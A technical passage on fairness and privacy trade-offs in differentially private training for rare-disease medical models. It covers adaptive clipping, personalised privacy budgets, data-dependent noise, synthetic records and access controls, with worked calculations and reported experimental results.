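Clipping in DP-SGD is a main reason some groups lose more accuracy than others, and pretraining does not change it. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, gave each group its own clipping norm. They based the norm on the length of the group's gradients because group size did not reliably predict the loss. In one set of census records, men outnumbered women two to one, but with private training accuracy fell by 7.4 points for men and 2.8 for women. In another, with equal numbers of men and women, it fell by 15.3 points for men and 4.7 for women. Men had longer gradients in both datasets.

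Each step of their method runs as follows.

1. For every group in the batch, the algorithm counts how many gradients are longer than a basic clipping norm C₀ and how many are not.
2. It adds noise to these counts.
3. It sets the group's clipping norm to C₀ · (1 + s_group / s_all), where s is the estimated share of gradients longer than C₀.
4. It clips every gradient to its group's norm, adds them up, and adds noise in proportion to the largest of the norms.

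Suppose a batch has 200 patients, four of them with a rare disease, and 20 gradients have norms above C₀, including all four from the rare-disease patients. The share of gradients above C₀ is then 100% for the rare group and 10% for the whole batch, so the rare group's clipping norm is 11C₀. The common group's clipping norm is about 1.8C₀.

The guarantee holds for everyone because the noise is scaled to the largest norm. The rare patients therefore gain nothing relative to the noise, because each can contribute 11 times as much as before but the noise is also 11 times as large. The method instead reduces the weight of the common patients to about a sixth of the rare patients' weight, which stops them from dominating the direction of the update. This also gives the common patients stronger protection.

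The second step is unreliable for small groups. If 50 of 10,000 patients have the disease, a batch of 256 will include only one or two of them on average. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 would usually exceed that count and could make it negative. Because the largest clipping norm sets the noise for all patients, a badly wrong estimate for one small group could make the whole update too noisy. Using every patient in every step would help, because the algorithm would then count all 50 patients with the disease.

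The theory that Xu and colleagues use implies a harder limit for small groups. For a model with one parameter, they bound the error in a group's gradient by the sum of the noise and the amount lost to clipping. The bound is smallest when the number of the group's gradients that are clipped is about 1/ε, where ε is the privacy budget for a single step. At ε = 0.1, that is ten gradients. If a group has fewer than ten patients in the batch, the bound is smallest at a clipping norm of zero, which means ignoring those patients.

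### Shrinking every gradient by the same factor

Esipova and colleagues propose a correction that requires no data on group membership. It multiplies all gradients by C/Z, where Z is a length that hardly any gradient exceeds, and clips the few longer ones to length C. Gradients no longer than Z keep their relative sizes, so their sum keeps its direction.

In the earlier example, 98 patients with common conditions had the gradient (1, 0) and two rare patients had (0, 49). Ordinary clipping to length 1 turned the sum into (98, 2). With Z = 49, every gradient shrinks to a 49th of its length and the sum is (2, 2), which points the same way as the unclipped sum. The rare patients' part is 2 in both cases, and the noise is the same. Correcting the direction this way reduces the common patients' part from 98 to 2. A majority of thousands can tolerate that loss, but a small federation may not be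 able to.

Esipova and colleagues tested the methods in their main digit experiment and on classifying celebrity photographs as male or female, with ε = 2.49.

| Method | Accuracy on 8s | Faces with glasses | Faces without glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DP-SGD | 26.3% | 74.0% | 86.5% |
| Separate clipping norms for groups | 59.3% | 79.7% | 91.8% |
| Same factor for all, Z fixed | 62.0% | 82.5% | 93.1% |
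| Same factor for all, Z adjusted | 65.5% | 84.5% | 94.2% |
| No privacy | 84.3% | 89.7% | 95.8% |

The fixed-Z version, from earlier work, discards gradients longer than Z. This is risky for patients with rare diseases, whose gradients tend to be the longest.

In the last private version, the algorithm adjusts Z after each step using a noisy count of long gradients. One person changes the count by at most 1, so the algorithm can add a lot of noise to it. The extra privacy loss was too small to change ε when rounded to three significant digits.

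The method may still clip a small cohort's gradients just as standard DP-SGD does. Z keeps falling until the share of gradients above a threshold reaches a preset level. If that level is 2% and the rare patients are 0.5% of the batch, Z could keep falling even if all of their gradients were above the threshold. Developers can prevent this by setting the threshold well below Z, but this shrinks everyone's gradients further. The experiment had roughly 500 images of the rare digit, so it does not show how the method behaves with 50.

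Not every adaptive method helps small groups. *Automatic clipping* rescales each gradient individually, so developers don't have to tune C. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) points out that this rescaling can disadvantage groups with long gradients, and proposes bounded adaptive clipping instead.

### Class weights and cut-offs

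Class weights raise a privacy problem in addition to the one that clipping causes. The pretraining study weighted each positive image by the ratio of negative to positive images. With 50 positive images among 12,000, the weight is 239. Removing one positive image raises the weight to 244, which changes the gradients of the other 49 unless clipping cancels the difference. The sum of the clipped gradients can then change by more than the clipping bound C. The study's privacy accounting covers only the noise in the training steps.

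A federation could fix this with little extra privacy loss by computing the weights from a count with added noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 gives μ = 0.2 for the count. Gaussian privacy parameters combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a total of μ = 1 would rise only to 1.02. The weight would then be wrong by about 10%, which hardly matters.

If noise has lowered the scores of all patients with a rare disease, but the model still ranks them above others, a lower cut-off for a positive result for that disease also restores sensitivity. No cut-off can help if the model has lost that ranking. Changing the cut-off causes no further privacy loss if the federation chooses it from outside data. If the federation uses data from the same few patients, it must add noise to that choice too.

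### When patients choose their own budgets

People with a stigmatised disease may ask for stronger privacy than others. Tian and colleagues study the case where each data owner sets a separate ε. An algorithm can give these patients stronger privacy by sampling them into fewer batches or by clipping their gradients to a smaller norm. In both cases, a patient's μ is roughly proportional to the sampling rate multiplied by the clipping norm, and lowering μ also reduces the patient's influence on the model.

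If 50 patients with a syndrome choose ε = 1 while everyone else chooses ε = 8, their μ is about 0.27 instead of 1.7, and they influence the model only as much as eight patients with ε = 8 would. Each patient's choice is reasonable, but together the choices make the model worse at recognising the syndrome in future patients.

Tian and colleagues' INO-SGD reduces the weight of patients on whom the model already performs well and leaves the private patients' gradients unchanged.

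1. The algorithm draws a batch and ranks its patients by the current model's error on them, from highest to lowest.
2. It clips each gradient to the norm that the patient's budget allows.
3. It gives full weight to most gradients and falling weights to a tail of fixed length at the low-error end.
4. It adds up the weighted gradients and adds noise as usual.

The guarantee holds because the weights fall gradually at the tail. Suppose all patients have a clipping norm of 1 and the last four have weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A new patient who joins with the lowest error gets a weight of 0.2 and raises the other four weights by 0.2 each. The gradient sum therefore changes by at most 5 × 0.2 = 1, which is the most the new patient's budget allows. A simpler rule that keeps only the eight highest errors would exceed this limit, because a new patient can add one full gradient and displace another,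 changing the sum by up to 2.

Ranking the patients costs no extra privacy, since the errors come from a model that earlier noise already protects.

In the main image experiments, INO-SGD raised accuracy for the more private groups by about 10%. Overall accuracy also rose, from 46.4% to 48.7% on a task with five types of fish (ε = 1) and five types of vehicle (ε = 5), and from 63.4% to 66.7% on a ten-class task with privacy budgets between 6 and 15. On the first task, randomly discarding between 10% and 50% of the less private owners' images lowered accuracy to between 43.9% and 40.7%. Ranking by requested privacy instead of by error left the least private owner's class with an accuracy of at most 0.2% in one ten-class experiment.

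Two tests used clinical data. One used 2,126 fetal heart recordings, with ε = 3 for pathological cases, 4 for suspicious ones and 5 for healthy ones. The other used 1,341 chest X-rays in each of three classes, with ε = 0.5 for the two kinds of pneumonia and 5 for healthy patients. INO-SGD again helped the groups with stronger privacy (lower ε), but sometimes made results slightly worse for the others. None of the tests of INO-SGD included a class with only tens of patients.

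The experiments give another reason to use pretraining. When a network learned the ten-class task from scratch, the budget ran out while accuracy on the more private classes was still in its initial drop. With features from a pretrained network, the drop came early enough for accuracy to recover.

Tian and colleagues checked the guarantee with the likelihood-ratio attack, using 512 comparison models. On the fish and vehicles, its AUROC was 0.563 for the group with ε = 1 and 0.663 for the group with ε = 5. The 0.563 is close to the maximum of about 0.58 that Gaussian noise allows at ε = 1, so the attack was a fairly demanding test. Their accounting omits the privacy loss from choosing the shape of the tail.

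INO-SGD would also be harder to use in a federation, because it has to rank the whole batch and no single party can do that if the hospitals don't share their patients' errors. Each hospital could rank its own patients, and the guarantee would still hold. But with the tail in the example, a hospital with only two patients would give them weights of 0.4 and 0.2, so small sites would need a shorter tail.

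The budgets are sensitive too. If mostly patients with one disease ask for ε = 0.5, a list of who asked for it reveals probable diagnoses. A federation could avoid this by setting the same strict budget for everyone, but then the model would also lose accuracy on common diagnoses.

### Noise that depends on the data

Changing the amount of noise during training does not in itself weaken the privacy guarantee. With all patients in every step, 100 steps with σ = 10 give μ = 1. So do 50 steps with σ = 20 followed by 50 with σ = 7.6, because the sum of 1/σ² is the same. The second schedule has about a quarter less noise in the last 50 steps, when the model is making finer adjustments. It is safe because the federation can set it before looking at any patient data.

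Hoang combined a schedule of this kind with a second adjustment, in which the noise for each block of parameters depends on how widely that block's values vary. The combination was more accurate than fixed noise, but the comparison did not hold total privacy equal. The second adjustment needs more care because, if a hospital measures the variation in its trained parameters before adding noise, the noise level itself carries information about its patients.

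*Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to individual images. Each hospital attacks its own data to find out which images need the most protection.

1. The hospital simulates a gradient inversion attack, which tries to reconstruct each image from the update it produces.
2. It measures how similar the reconstruction is to the original and turns the result into a risk score between 0 and 1.
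3. It gives images with high scores a smaller share of the privacy budget, and therefore more noise.
4. It trains with these individual noise levels and sends the result to the server.

On a COVID-19 imaging dataset at ε = 1, accuracy was 59%, compared with 42% and 45% for two earlier methods, and the reconstructions resembled the originals less.

However, the stated budget is doubtful because the scores come directly from the patients' images and the published algorithm adds no noise to them. An observer may be able to work out the noise level from an update. If the update has a million parameters and is mostly noise, the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.1%. If a hospital's noise level jumps in one round, the server could infer that the batch included an unusually recognisable patient. An image of a rare face could cause such a jump. Esipova and colleagues avoid this problem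 by adjusting Z only through a noisy count, and a hospital could treat its risk scores in the same way.

Adding more noise to the riskiest images also has the same effect as setting a stricter individual privacy budget for them. Zheng and colleagues note that rare or anomalous data may be more vulnerable because it changes the model more. Their method would then better protect patients with a distinctive syndrome, but the model would learn less about the syndrome. The scores measure only reconstruction risk, and noise that prevents reconstruction can still leave it easy to detect whether a patient's data was used in training.

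### Synthetic records and averaged encodings

A federation could release artificial patient records instead of a diagnostic model. It would train a generator with DP-SGD and use it to produce any number of records. These would have the same privacy guarantee as the generator, because post-processing does not weaken differential privacy. Researchers could then compare network designs or tune learning rates on the records without using more of the privacy budget, whereas repeated private training would use more each time.

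Developers could also use the generator to produce 1,000 synthetic patients with a rare syndrome. This oversampling causes no further privacy loss, whereas copying real records before training would. But the 1,000 records contain only what the generator learned from the k real patients. A large generator has the same signal-to-noise ratio as a large diagnostic network, so with a strict privacy budget and few patients it will tend to produce generic or wrong records. Anyone training on them would also need real patients' data to check for this.

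Synthetic records are not necessarily private, because a generator trained without differential privacy can reproduce real patients' records from its training data. The risk is likely to be higher for a rare-disease patient whose record resembles no others.

A simpler release may suit small cohorts better. Suppose a pretrained encoder turns every face into a list of numbers with total length 1. For each syndrome, the hospitals add up the encodings of their patients and then add Gaussian noise once. Anyone can compare a new patient's encoding with these noisy sums. If k patients share a syndrome, the noise in the average similarity has a standard deviation of

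1/(kμ).

The standard deviation of the noise does not depend on the number of features, because each comparison uses only one direction. Similarity runs from −1 to 1, and with μ = 1 the standard deviation is 0.02 for 50 patients, 0.14 for seven and 1 for a single patient. If each patient has only one syndrome, the federation can release the sums for all syndromes without increasing the total μ.

The noise would hardly matter with 50 patients, but it might with seven, because the search covers 204 syndromes. The largest of 204 random errors is typically almost three standard deviations, or about 0.4. An error that large could rank the wrong syndrome first. If 16 hospitals each added the full noise, all these errors would be four times as large.

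These figures are calculations, not results from patients, and they assume that the encoder separates the syndromes well. The number of patients with each syndrome also needs its own protection, as does the encoder unless the federation trained it on data that is really public. In a system like federated GestaltMatcher, noisy sums could replace the gallery of individual faces, but syndromes with only one or two patients, for which a match would help most, would then drop out of the search.

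### Restricting access instead of adding noise

Hospitals can also train with secure aggregation, without adding noise, and control who uses the model. This approach is attractive for rare diseases mainly because it avoids the accuracy loss from differential privacy.

Some medical datasets already set conditions for access. According to *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, users of two of its six datasets must complete training in the protection of research subjects and sign an agreement not to identify anyone. Users of the Aachen X-rays need a written cooperation agreement and may wait four weeks for an answer. A federation could set comparable conditions for access to its model, or keep the model on hospital servers and return only diagnoses.

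| Measure | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | The shared model, which every member hospital receives, and individual updates if there are only two members |
| Access for hospital staff only | Misused or stolen accounts, and copies that members already hold |
| Diagnoses without probabilities | Patients for whom a correct diagnosis is itself a sign of membership |
| Contracts and training for users | Attacks by anyone who ignores the rules or never agreed to them |

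Hiding the probabilities can help a good deal. In Pareja Monturiol and colleagues' experiment on rare tumours, it reduced the accuracy of the attack on the averaged regression to about chance. It protects a patient less when nobody else in the training data has the same syndrome. If the model could otherwise only guess among 204 syndromes, a correct answer is about 200 times as likely for a memorised member as for someone outside the training set, so one query may be enough to reveal membership.

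Access rules have no equivalent of ε. Their strength depends on how well every hospital enforces them for as long as the model is in use, and closing an account does not recover a stolen copy. A federation can combine access rules with noise in the model. At the very large budgets that Ziller and colleagues tested, noise prevented image reconstruction with almost no loss of accuracy. Someone with a stolen copy could still try membership inference, because such large budgets provide practically no guarantee against it.
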